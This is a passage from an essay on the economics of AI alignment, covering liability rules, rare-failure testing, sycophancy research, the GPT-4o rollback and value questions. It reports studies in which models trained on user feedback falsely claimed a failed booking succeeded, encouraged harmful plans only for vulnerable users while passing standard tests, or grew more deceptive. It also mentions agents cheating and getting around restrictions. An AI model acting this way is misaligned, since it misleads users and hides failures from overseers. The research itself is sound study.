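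Businesses have much less reason to prevent harm from agents that all do exactly what their owners want. Suppose 500 patients each tell an assistant to get them a doctor's appointment as soon as possible. Each assistant holds appointments at four clinics and cancels three the night before. The patients are happy, but their assistants have tied up 1,500 appointments that other people needed. A patient who asks the assistant to hold only one appointment waits longer and barely helps anyone else. Better instruction-following would make the problem worse, because the assistants would find free appointments faster.

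The clinics could solve this by charging a $20 deposit for each booking, but only because they know who is causing the problem and can refuse to deal with them. When trading agents set off a crash like the one in 2010, the people who lose their savings have no such power over the agents' owners.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger harm of this kind. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions have less reason to care what people want. A firm that keeps human managers may lose to one that replaces them with AI, and a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies can more easily ignore voters. These changes reinforce each other, since people who have lost their jobs have less money to influence politics.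 All of this can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone or seeking power.

People might see that they are losing bargaining power and organize to protect it, especially if their AI assistants warned them. Pensioners show that a group can keep a great deal of political influence without working, but they live among voters who do work, and their governments still depend on those voters. The main disagreement is whether legal rights such as votes and property would protect people once nobody needed their labor. Following instructions more accurately wouldn't enable an assistant to restore its owner's bargaining power, and it would make the assistant a better replacement for an employee.

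### Making companies pay

Governments could reduce the gap between private and social losses by making companies pay for more of the harm they risk. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes several ways to do this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts could hold developers liable for some kinds of harm without proof of negligence, and governments could require developers to carry insurance. Courts could also award extra damages for a small incident if the same fault could have caused a catastrophe.

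The extra damages are meant to get around the cap on what a company can pay. In the earlier example, the company bears $100 million of society's $2 billion expected annual loss, leaving $1.9 billion uncovered. If the same faults cause two small incidents a year and courts hold the company liable for half of them, there would be one judgment a year, and it would need to include $1.9 billion in extra damages. The company could pay this, though it could not pay for a $2 trillion disaster.

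| Rule | Company's expected loss per year | Share of society's $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $100 million | 5% |
| Courts always hold the company liable | $200 million | 10% |
| The same, with another $300 billion of insurance | $500 million | 25% |
| No change, except extra damages for small incidents | $2 billion | 100% |

Insurance could also help, because an insurer that has to pay for accidents will want to inspect the company's testing and can charge a careful company less. But the insurer needs a rough estimate of *p*, and nobody has a record of AI disasters from which to calculate it. If the insurer charges every company the same, none gains anything by being careful. Askell and colleagues also thought some losses might be too large for any insurer to cover.

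To set extra damages, a court also has to estimate how likely a catastrophe was. After the Hugging Face incident, experts could honestly have disagreed by a factor of a thousand about how likely the same faults were to cause one. Large damages would also give companies a strong reason to hide small incidents. OpenAI published a detailed account of its agents' behavior and gave outside researchers about 1,300 transcripts. Its lawyers would probably have advised against this if each transcript could have added to a billion-dollar judgment.

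Lawsuits come too late for the largest disasters. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, Hovenkamp (2026) writes that Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, believes existing law, the courts and the commission can deal with dangerous AI products. Hovenkamp objects that if enforcement after the fact worked so well, there would be little need for organizations that set standards in advance for things like buildings and electrical goods.

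Three American states have passed laws that apply before any harm occurs. California's has been in force since January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's takes effect in January 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law is similar but will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

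These laws do not put a realistic price on a disaster. A $1 million fine is one two-thousandth of society's expected yearly loss in the example. The laws are more likely to help by making risks visible. A company that has to report an incident quickly can't hide it from victims for months, and audits would give insurers and courts some of the evidence they lack. How much the laws help depends largely on which incidents count as serious. A breach that exposed only government statistics might not qualify.

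### Very low failure rates

Customers stop caring about reliability long before it is high enough to prevent disasters. Suppose an agent does something badly wrong in one task out of a million. A business that gives it 10,000 tasks a year will see such a failure about once a century and has no reason to pay for anything better. But if the developer's customers together give its agents a billion tasks a year, about 1,000 such failures will occur each year. If one in a million of these failures turns into a disaster, *p* is 0.001, as in the example.

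The developer cannot measure a risk that small by ordinary testing. If a model fails at a rate *f* per task, the chance that it completes *n* tasks without failing is (1 − *f*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*fn*) when *f* is small. This chance drops below 5 percent when *fn* is about 3. To be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million tasks without a failure. At an assumed 10 cents per task, that costs $300,000.

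The disaster rate in the example is one in a trillion tasks. Testing for it directly would take three trillion tasks and cost $300 billion, which is more than the company is worth. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that failures are independent. Copies of a model share its faults, so an unusual event that causes one copy to fail may cause thousands to fail on the same day.

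Researchers would have to estimate such risks indirectly. They could search for the situations most likely to make a model fail instead of waiting for them to occur by chance. They could also measure milder, more common misbehavior and try to estimate how often it leads to something worse. OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face incident suggests this is possible, since cheating and attempts to get around restrictions had been rising during training, weeks before the models broke into anything.

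Companies now have good reasons to train agents to stop when a task is impossible and to ignore instructions from strangers' agents, because failures at both have embarrassed them. Outside money for that work would probably replace a lot of what companies would spend themselves. They have much less reason to reduce a failure rate that already satisfies every customer, or to limit the damage from a disaster that would bankrupt them anyway. The foundation's $10 million is too little to pay for three trillion tests, but it could fund research into which common kinds of misbehavior predict rare disasters.

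## When users reward behavior that harms them

A woman tells an AI assistant that she has stopped speaking to her sister after an argument about a borrowed car, and asks whether she was right. The assistant assures her that she was protecting her boundaries. She gives the answer a thumbs-up and doesn't call her sister. Obedient agents that tie up a clinic's appointments harm strangers, but this answer mainly harms the customer, who is satisfied and will probably keep paying.

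Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them. A company can train a model to be sycophantic without intending to. Suppose 100 people each ask about a quarrel they had, and 40 of them were in the wrong. If the model tells everyone the truth, it gets a thumbs-up from 50 of the 60 who were right and 10 of the 40 who were wrong, or 60 in total. If it tells everyone they were right, it gets the same 50 plus 30 from the other 40, or 80 in total. Training on these ratings makes the flattering answer more likely. Training on return visits or sales has the same weakness if flattered people come back more often or buy more.

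Companies pay the raters they hire for RLHF but get ratings from users for free. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) points out that user ratings are also easier for a model to exploit. A hired rater usually judges other people's conversations, so the model has no information about the rater, whereas a user may have just told the model about her beliefs and worries.

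Ratings are not the only source of flattery, and may not be the main one. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. After the models learned to imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were at least 92 percent as high as after the later stage of training on preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. We can't learn from these open models what happens when a company adds ratings from its own customers. But if most flattery comes from earlier training, the commercial question is whether customers would reward a company for removing it.

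### What users think of flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 AI models with people. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writer of every post to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the writer's behavior 51 percent of the time on average. The models also endorsed 47 percent of a set of harmful actions that included lying and forging a signature, counting only answers that clearly took a side.

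The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 25 percent higher on how right they had been and were about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more, thought its answers were better, and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again. Participants often called the flattering models "objective" or "fair", so many apparently didn't realize they were being flattered.

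The experiments measured people's intentions just after a single conversation, not whether they later made up with anyone. Cheng and colleagues compared a supportive model only with a critical one, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. The results therefore show that people prefer a model that takes their side to one that criticizes them, but not that a company would gain by making its current model more flattering, or that people would have done better without any AI advice.

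Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested both possibilities. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. Participants then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 experts asked for predictions, 82 percent had expected the ordinary chatbot to push these people further apart.

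A biased adviser can still be useful if it mentions something the person hadn't considered and the person allows for the bias. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot had almost no effect on people's choices compared with deciding alone. Participants found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this last difference was only marginally significant. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already provide about as much flattery as users want.

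Users may want a model to agree with them as much as it ordinarily does, even when a more honest model would serve them better. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different instructions and then repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions. Under this pressure, its accuracy was 59.6 percent with no special instructions, 81.9 percent when told to put accuracy before agreement, and 8.7 percent when told to flatter. In two further studies, about 400 people discussed political topics or got feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one, even though it was told to be respectful. They did not rate the flattering versions higher than the ordinary one.

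Naveed and Fain could have missed small differences because only about 50 people used each version in each study. But their results, like Conlon and Schwardmann's, suggest that a company gains little by adding flattery to a current model. Naveed and Fain's results also suggest that a company may lose approval by removing the flattery already there. If so, competition keeps sycophancy from growing but doesn't eliminate it.

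### Training models to win approval

Williams and colleagues studied what could happen if a company trained much harder on user ratings. They started with a small version of Llama 3 that already had safety training. The model talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained it on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

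In one setting, a user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Because users disliked hearing about the error, the model learned to say it had made the booking. In another, it learned to encourage simulated users who wanted to use drugs or commit violence, because they rewarded it for supporting them.

Most real users would presumably not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues also tried making only 2 percent of users susceptible. The model learned to recognize these users from what they revealed about themselves, and it encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored about the same as before training on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. A company that relied on average ratings and standard tests would have seen happier users and no new problems.

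Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful advice, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. The researchers also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the model being trained from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

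In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models compete for customers, votes and attention. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts based on real product descriptions, biographies and news articles. A language model playing 20 people chose between competing messages and explained its choices. El and Zou trained the writers on the winning messages and the explanations, then used another model to look for deception. An untrained model would win 50 percent of its contests in the table.

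| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained version | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

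Deception increased in five of the six rows, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. The increases look larger as percentages of the starting rate. El and Zou's summary reports 188.6 percent more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. It doesn't mention that Llama's disinformation fell. It also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods.

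The table also doesn't show that deception won the contests. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but hardly sold any better. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, but those descriptions may also have improved in ways unrelated to deception. The case also differs from the woman's quarrel with her sister, because the AI company's customer here is the seller and the deceived shopper is a third party. It still belongs with sycophancy because the people who reward the message are the people it misleads.

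Simulated users can show that a training method will find and exploit a weakness, but not how common the weakness is. Williams and colleagues decided what their users would reward, and El and Zou's voters were a single language model playing different roles. Neither study included customers who eventually discover the truth, such as a traveler who learns at the airport that they have no ticket and may never use the assistant again. Companies also combine user ratings with many other signals and train much larger models.

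*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions from real customers and testing each version on at least a million requests. It reports that reactions increased with the weight given to them in training, and that the version with the greatest weight also began ending conversations unnecessarily. This fault is odd but mild compared with encouraging drug use, which suggests that a moderate amount of user feedback does not automatically produce the behavior seen in the simulations.

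### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update from ChatGPT in April 2025 is the best-documented case at a large company. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believed that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger, and urged them to act on impulse.

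Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was "slightly off". OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but it had not asked the testers to look for it, and its release checks did not test for it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' impressions because the users liked it.

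The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

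The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to an excerpt in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, but OpenAI overruled the team when tests showed that users kept coming back. If that is right, OpenAI knew more about the problem than it implied when it described a "blind spot" in its tests.

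In the market's defense, OpenAI withdrew the update within days without any law requiring it to, and an outside donor could hardly have acted so quickly. User feedback helped cause the problem, but it also helped reveal it. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and to block a release over a model's personality even when users liked it.

But OpenAI reacted only after the flattery became obvious. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's reprint of the Times article, reports that OpenAI's leaders began receiving strange emails in March, a month before the update, from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Because these emails began before the update, restoring an earlier version probably didn't solve the whole problem. According to The Decoder, the Times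 found about 50 mental health crises with alleged links to ChatGPT, including nine hospitalizations and three deaths. The Times also reported that OpenAI, despite stronger safeguards, still treated returning users as an important measure of success.

### Flattery since the withdrawal

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and they found no significant change since 2024. These results count equally against the fear that competition makes models steadily more sycophantic and the hope that the bad publicity in April taught companies to remove flattery in general.

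A single company's record can be less steady. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored three generations of Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, with higher scores meaning more sycophantic behavior. The average rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0, leaving the newest generation no better than the oldest.

Averages can also hide the conversations in which flattery matters most. In a passage Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic reported sycophantic behavior in 38 percent of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships, which it described as exceptions. Users are unlikely to discover a mistake in either kind of conversation. If an assistant praises faulty code, the user finds out when the program crashes, but nothing comparable happens when it approves of a decision to leave a partner.

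Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for more serious harm: cases in which the model might distort someone's view of reality, make moral judgments for them or take over personal decisions. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote romantic messages that people seemed to send unchanged. The most common severe risk, that of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day could have up to 100,000 such cases daily.

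The researchers also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. When people had already acted on the advice in a way that didn't fit their values, ratings were below average, often because they regretted it. But ratings were still above average when people seemed to have adopted a false belief without noticing the harm.

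User ratings did not carry over directly into Anthropic's training. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts to tempt Claude into taking over people's judgment, and had the reward model choose the best of up to 32 answers. The chosen answers were about as likely to take over people's judgment as answers picked at random. Anthropic's training had apparently removed much of the reward for such behavior without adding a penalty for it.

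### What satisfied customers pay for

This evidence narrows the premise that companies profit from aligning AI with their users. Companies profit from giving users what they approve of, and approval is a poor guide to users' interests when users never learn what better advice would have been. Much of the personal advice people get from AI is what economists call a credence good, something whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it, as with some medical treatments and car repairs.

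Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other quality when asked what they expect of AI. But a customer who wants an honest assistant in general may dislike its honest answer about her sister. Better instruction-following would help if she asked for blunt criticism and got praise. If she only asked for advice, the company has to decide whether to serve the preference she states in a survey or the one she shows when she rates answers.

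Some customers will defend the flattering version. Yang and colleagues mention a backlash from people who had come to depend on GPT-4o, alongside lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots. A company that makes its model more honest may therefore lose loyal users immediately to avoid lawsuits that may never come. However, Conlon and Schwardmann found that people preferred the newer GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o for reasons other than greater sycophancy. Companies may be able to make a model somewhat more honest and still keep users if they also improve it in other ways.

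After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Suppose the company in the earlier example asked its 100 users for a second rating a month later. If 25 of the 30 people the flattering model had wrongly reassured regretted taking its advice, that model's total would fall from 80 to 55, below the honest model's 60. Training on the later ratings would favor honesty. But if only 10 of them had realized their mistake, the flattering model would still score higher, 70 to 60. Delayed ratings help only with mistakes that people eventually discover, and a flattering assistant can make them harder to discover. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which is what the woman would need to hear to change her mind about her sister.

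## Questions of value that no customer pays to answer

The sister in that example never used the assistant, so no user rating will reflect how its advice harmed her. Even if the company knew which answers its users would later regret, it would still have to decide how much weight to give her interests against those of the person who pays. Many decisions that people hand to AI systems involve choices like this, and few customers would pay extra for research on how to make them well.

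### Choices behind ordinary requests

A landlord asks an assistant for the letter most likely to persuade a tenant to move out before her lease ends. A polite and truthful letter may work mainly because the tenant doesn't know she can stay. The assistant could write it, suggest adding a sentence about her rights, or refuse to write it without that sentence. The landlord's instruction is clear, but the assistant still has to decide how to weigh a user's interests against those of someone the user affects.

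Other questions arise because people disagree. Suppose a school wants a rule for what its assistant should do when pupils ask about contraception, and three equal-sized groups of parents rank the options differently.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | answer | refer to a teacher | decline |
| B | refer to a teacher | decline | answer |
| C | decline | answer | refer to a teacher |

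Groups A and C would rather have the assistant answer than refer pupils to a teacher. Groups A and B would rather it refer pupils than decline, and groups B and C would rather it decline than answer. Whichever rule the school picks, there is another that two-thirds of the parents prefer.

Some of the people affected are not yet born and cannot be consulted. Suppose a city has an AI agent compare two sites for burying industrial waste, and the cheaper site will cause $1 million of damage in 200 years. Economists usually discount future harm by a fixed percentage per year. At 3 percent the damage counts as about $2,700 today, and at 1 percent as about $137,000. If the safer site costs $50,000 more, the agent will recommend the cheaper site at 3 percent and the safer one at 1 percent. One reason to discount is that future people may be richer, but someone can also choose a high rate because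 they think future people's interests matter less.

An AI system may also have to act when it is unclear which moral view is right. Suppose a farmer asks for the cheapest ventilation for 50,000 chickens, and the cheapest fans would save $10,000 a year but leave the birds in pain on hot days. The system assigns an 80 percent probability to the view that this pain doesn't matter and 20 percent to the view that each bird's suffering is as bad as losing $5 a year. It will recommend the cheap fans if it acts only on the likelier view. But if it weights the harm by its probability, the expected harm is 0.2 × 50,000 × $5, or $50,000 a year, which exceeds the saving, so it will recommend better fans. The same problem arises in deciding how people should treat AI systems, since nobody knows whether they can suffer.

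### A study worth $100 million

Suppose it would cost researchers $5 million to develop and test a good method for handling such cases. Once they published it, every AI company could copy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives unpatented scientific ideas as an example of a public good. Most of the people the method would benefit, such as the tenant and the people living near the waste in 200 years, are also not customers of the company that uses it.

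An ordinary product is worth making if some buyer values it at more than it costs. The test for a public good is different because everyone can use it at once. If person *i* would gain *b*ᵢ from a project that costs *C*, the project is worth funding when

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ > *C*

This is a simple form of a condition named after the economist Paul Samuelson. The lecture notes *Public Goods and Private Goods* give a more exact version for projects that can vary in size. Society should expand such a project until everyone's combined gain from a little more of it equals the extra cost.

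If the $5 million study is worth $1 to each of 100 million people, its total benefit is 20 times its cost. The customers of a company that serves a tenth of those people would gain $10 million, but the company would keep only what it could charge them before competitors copied the method. If it kept 2 percent of that gain, it would take in $200,000 and lose $4.8 million on the study.

Two percent is a realistic figure for innovation in general. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) concluded that producers captured only a "minuscule fraction" of the benefits of technological progress between 1948 and 2001. He put the share at about 2.2 percent, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, because innovators initially capture about 7 percent and that share shrinks over time. Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Why the Private Sector Underinvests in Innovation*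 gives a much higher estimate of between a third and a half for the original inventor. The next table applies both estimates to the benefit that the company's own customers get from the study.

| People the company serves | Gain if it keeps 2 percent | Gain if it keeps a third to a half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $200,000 | $3.3–5 million |
| 100 million | $2 million | $33–50 million |

A company with a tenth of the market doesn't profit from the study even on the highest estimate. But American companies still spend far more on R&D than their government does, because some projects are valuable enough that a small share of the benefit covers the cost. If the company in the example captured 2 percent of the benefit, it would pay for the study as long as each of its 10 million customers gained more than $25.

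Companies could also share the cost. Suppose two of them would each gain $3 million from a $5 million study. If they split the bill, each comes out $500,000 ahead. If only one pays, it loses $2 million while the other gains $3 million. Each company does better by leaving the study to the other, so the study may go unfunded, even though both would profit from an enforceable agreement to split the cost.

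### Arrow and Nelson on basic research

Economists worked out much of this reasoning by studying invention. Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gives three reasons to expect companies to spend too little on research. Research is risky, and a company can capture only part of what a result is worth. Reusing a result also costs almost nothing, so any price that pays for the research will stop some people from using the result.

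Arrow expected companies to underinvest most in basic research, whose results mainly help people do more research. For example, someone who discovers that a metal resists high heat might charge people who use the metal, but could hardly charge another inventor who is inspired to test similar metals. A company is likely to profit from basic research only if it keeps others from using the results, which slows everyone else down.

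Research on value questions resembles basic research in that its results are not products but may help other researchers. For example, a good argument about what people owe to animals may help them work out how an assistant should answer a farmer's questions about livestock. Secrecy would also defeat much of the research's purpose, because a tenant, for instance, has little reason to trust a company's secret formula for weighing her interests against her landlord's.

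Arrow also described a paradox about selling information. Buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. This difficulty may never go away for moral advice, which is a credence good, meaning that buyers can't easily judge its quality even after they have paid for it. As Wei Dai feared, people may be unable to tell good philosophy from bad.

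A company that served everyone could keep more of the benefit, but Arrow found that a monopolist has a weaker incentive to innovate because it already profits from its existing product. It gains only the difference between its old profits and its new ones. If customers have no alternative, they will keep paying for an assistant that gives poor moral advice.

Richard Nelson, another economist, had published a similar account of basic research in 1959. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) still agreed with most of what he had written in those years, including his preference for universities and public laboratories because they are more inclined to publish. But he had come to think that market failure was an incomplete explanation of why universities do so much basic research. Showing that companies do something badly does not establish that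 anyone else does it well, so an explanation must also cover how scientists work together and how universities reward them.

Nelson had also changed his mind about how far basic research is from practical use. In two surveys about which academic fields had contributed most to their success, R&D executives mostly named fields organized around practical problems, such as materials science and computer science. Some research on values may also be close to practical use. A company that sells an assistant to schools needs some policy on contraception before term starts, but it can indefinitely put off deciding what it owes to people living 200 years from now.

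### What people would ask an obedient AI to do

Customers might demand better answers to value questions if they became rich enough to worry less about themselves. One argument against expecting this is that AI that reliably does what people want will act like a huge rise in income, and people will probably spend most of it as they spend money now, on themselves, their families and their friends. In 2019 the median American household devoted only 3.1 percent of its spending to gifts and charity.

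A household that spends $60,000 a year gives away about $1,900 of it. If AI made the household ten times as rich and its habits stayed the same, it would give away about $19,000, but its other spending would rise from about $58,000 to $581,000. This would be good for most people, but bad for anyone who is harmed by what the household buys and has no money to bid against it. Many people dislike animal suffering, but most of them still eat meat. If allowing AI systems to suffer made them cheaper to train or more productive, customers might accept that too.

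The obedient AI that companies expect to sell would still follow laws and common moral rules. But these laws and rules reflect what ordinary people accept, so they allow people to eat meat.

One critic doubted that selfish desires would keep growing. The critic argued that a person can use only so many houses, and that after a million years of progress most resources might go to people with moral goals large enough to absorb them. The reply was that people today are far richer than their ancestors and do not obviously give away a larger share. The critic was also more worried about mistakes than about selfishness, and would rather make people better at philosophy than less selfish. The reply was that economic forces have influenced history much more than moral reasoning has.

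People may care about others more than their spending suggests, because they sometimes vote for rules that they don't follow as shoppers. In 2018 Californians voted by a wide margin to ban the sale of eggs from caged hens, when most eggs sold in the United States came from caged hens. One shopper who pays more for cage-free eggs has almost no effect on how farmers treat hens, whereas a law changes what every farmer does. So people who would never pay for a more considerate assistant might still support a law requiring one.

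### Governance demand

Critch's idea of governance demand covers this kind of pressure. His example is Twitter's decision to keep a policy on civic integrity, which he thinks the company made partly because its own employees wanted one. When a company meets such a demand, it shows that the demand is feasible, which makes it harder for competitors to claim otherwise.

Critch wants researchers to start on a problem before anyone demands a solution, because companies find it harder to resist a demand once the methods to meet it exist. He warns researchers not to exaggerate how complete their solutions are, because the strategy depends on people believing them when they call a demand reasonable.

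Critch associates future demands most with computational social choice, the study of how to use algorithms to make group decisions. Once many people delegate to many powerful AI systems, he expects events to move too fast for people to follow, so society will need other algorithms to hold those systems to account. These algorithms would need principles that most people can accept, which Critch calls an "algorithmic social contract", a borrowed term. He thinks people could in principle slow down or ban some uses of AI instead, but doubts that existing laws are developed enough to manage an economy with so much delegation to AI.

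Governance demand helps most with questions about living people who know that something is harming them. Tenants can organize and parents can complain to a school. Future people, animals and AI systems can't do either, so pressure on their behalf comes only from people who care about them. A well-organized industry can also create governance demand for an answer that suits it, such as a high discount rate for long-term pollution.

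### Companies that write down their values

AI companies already spend money on value questions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, announced a version of the Spec built around five main values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says care includes attention to the circumstances of people whom a model's work affects, which would cover the landlord's tenant.

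OpenAI has commercial reasons to do this. It wants its models to use good judgment in situations that their instructions don't cover, and so do businesses that leave agents to work alone. A public document also lets customers and regulators know what to expect. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that OpenAI released an earlier version under a license that lets anyone copy it. This fits the economists' account of who can use the result, but it also shows that a company may pay for something its competitors can use for free.

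The Spec doesn't tell a model exactly how to weigh the tenant against the landlord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that few people would disagree with the five values, but that the values often conflict. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. OpenAI moved the principle about controlling side effects to a level where users can override it. Mowshowitz was sad to see this, though a Claude model told him it made no practical difference.

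On larger questions, OpenAI deliberately leaves the decision to people. It warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". The model should instead help users think about consequences they have overlooked. This limit is sensible, but it leaves open which discount rate the city should use. OpenAI also acknowledged that its current models did not fully live up to the new Spec.

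Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts more emphasis on character and virtue than OpenAI's Model Spec, which Mowshowitz describes as a set of principles and rules of action. Neither company can learn from its sales which approach is morally better. The January 2026 version of the constitution asks Claude to treat moral questions as open and to take several ethical views seriously instead of adopting one. Anthropic gains a model that can respond sensibly to requests nobody foresaw, and a reputation that may attract customers and staff. But humility does not determine how much weight to give a 20 percent chance that chickens' pain matters.

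OpenAI has paid outsiders to work on how to combine people's values. In 2023 its nonprofit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help decide what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI could learn which methods work and claim more legitimacy for its decisions at a total cost of $1 million, a fifth of the price of the study in the earlier example. Because it did not promise to follow the results, the grants could help answer how a company might consult the public, but not which decisions it should hand over.

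In these examples, companies mainly pay for answers they need to run a product. A company releasing an assistant has to decide, at least by default, what the assistant will write for a landlord. The company can write the rules itself, so it doesn't have to decide how to combine the values of people who disagree.

### Cruelty to AI models

Anthropic's ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models is harder to explain by customers' needs. The company announced it on October 8, 2026, to take effect on November 12. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that the ban applies only in extreme cases and does not cover ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Anthropic considers it highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, that is, whether their interests matter for their own sake.

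Anthropic loses very little business from the ban, because few customers want to abuse a model at length, and those who do are probably not its most valuable ones. The ban may also improve the company's reputation or please employees who worry about the issue. A precaution with so little downside is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if the welfare of its models conflicted with its business, though none of this shows that the company is insincere.

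If models can suffer, the important questions may be whether training hurts them, whether it is wrong to end a conversation or retire a model, and whether a million copies matter a million times as much as one. Answering these questions could oblige Anthropic to change how it trains every model. That possibility gives the company a reason to avoid studying them, which it doesn't have in the case of abusive users. Outside research on these questions would therefore probably displace little of the company's own.

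Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, thinks this concern is mistaken. He argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He also calls protecting model welfare "very dangerous" because, he says, a model that learns in training that its welfare matters will be very hard to control (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*, 2026).

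These objections are separate, since someone could think that models suffer and still worry about telling them so. The danger he describes also comes from what developers teach a model, and a company can ban abusive users without teaching its models anything about their own welfare. His warning applies more to a policy that gives models reasons to resist their developers. Neither company is an ideal judge of whether its models can suffer, because both have an interest in the answer. Microsoft would face fewer restrictions if models had no moral status, while Anthropic can present itself as the more considerate supplier.

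### Whether public money would produce good answers

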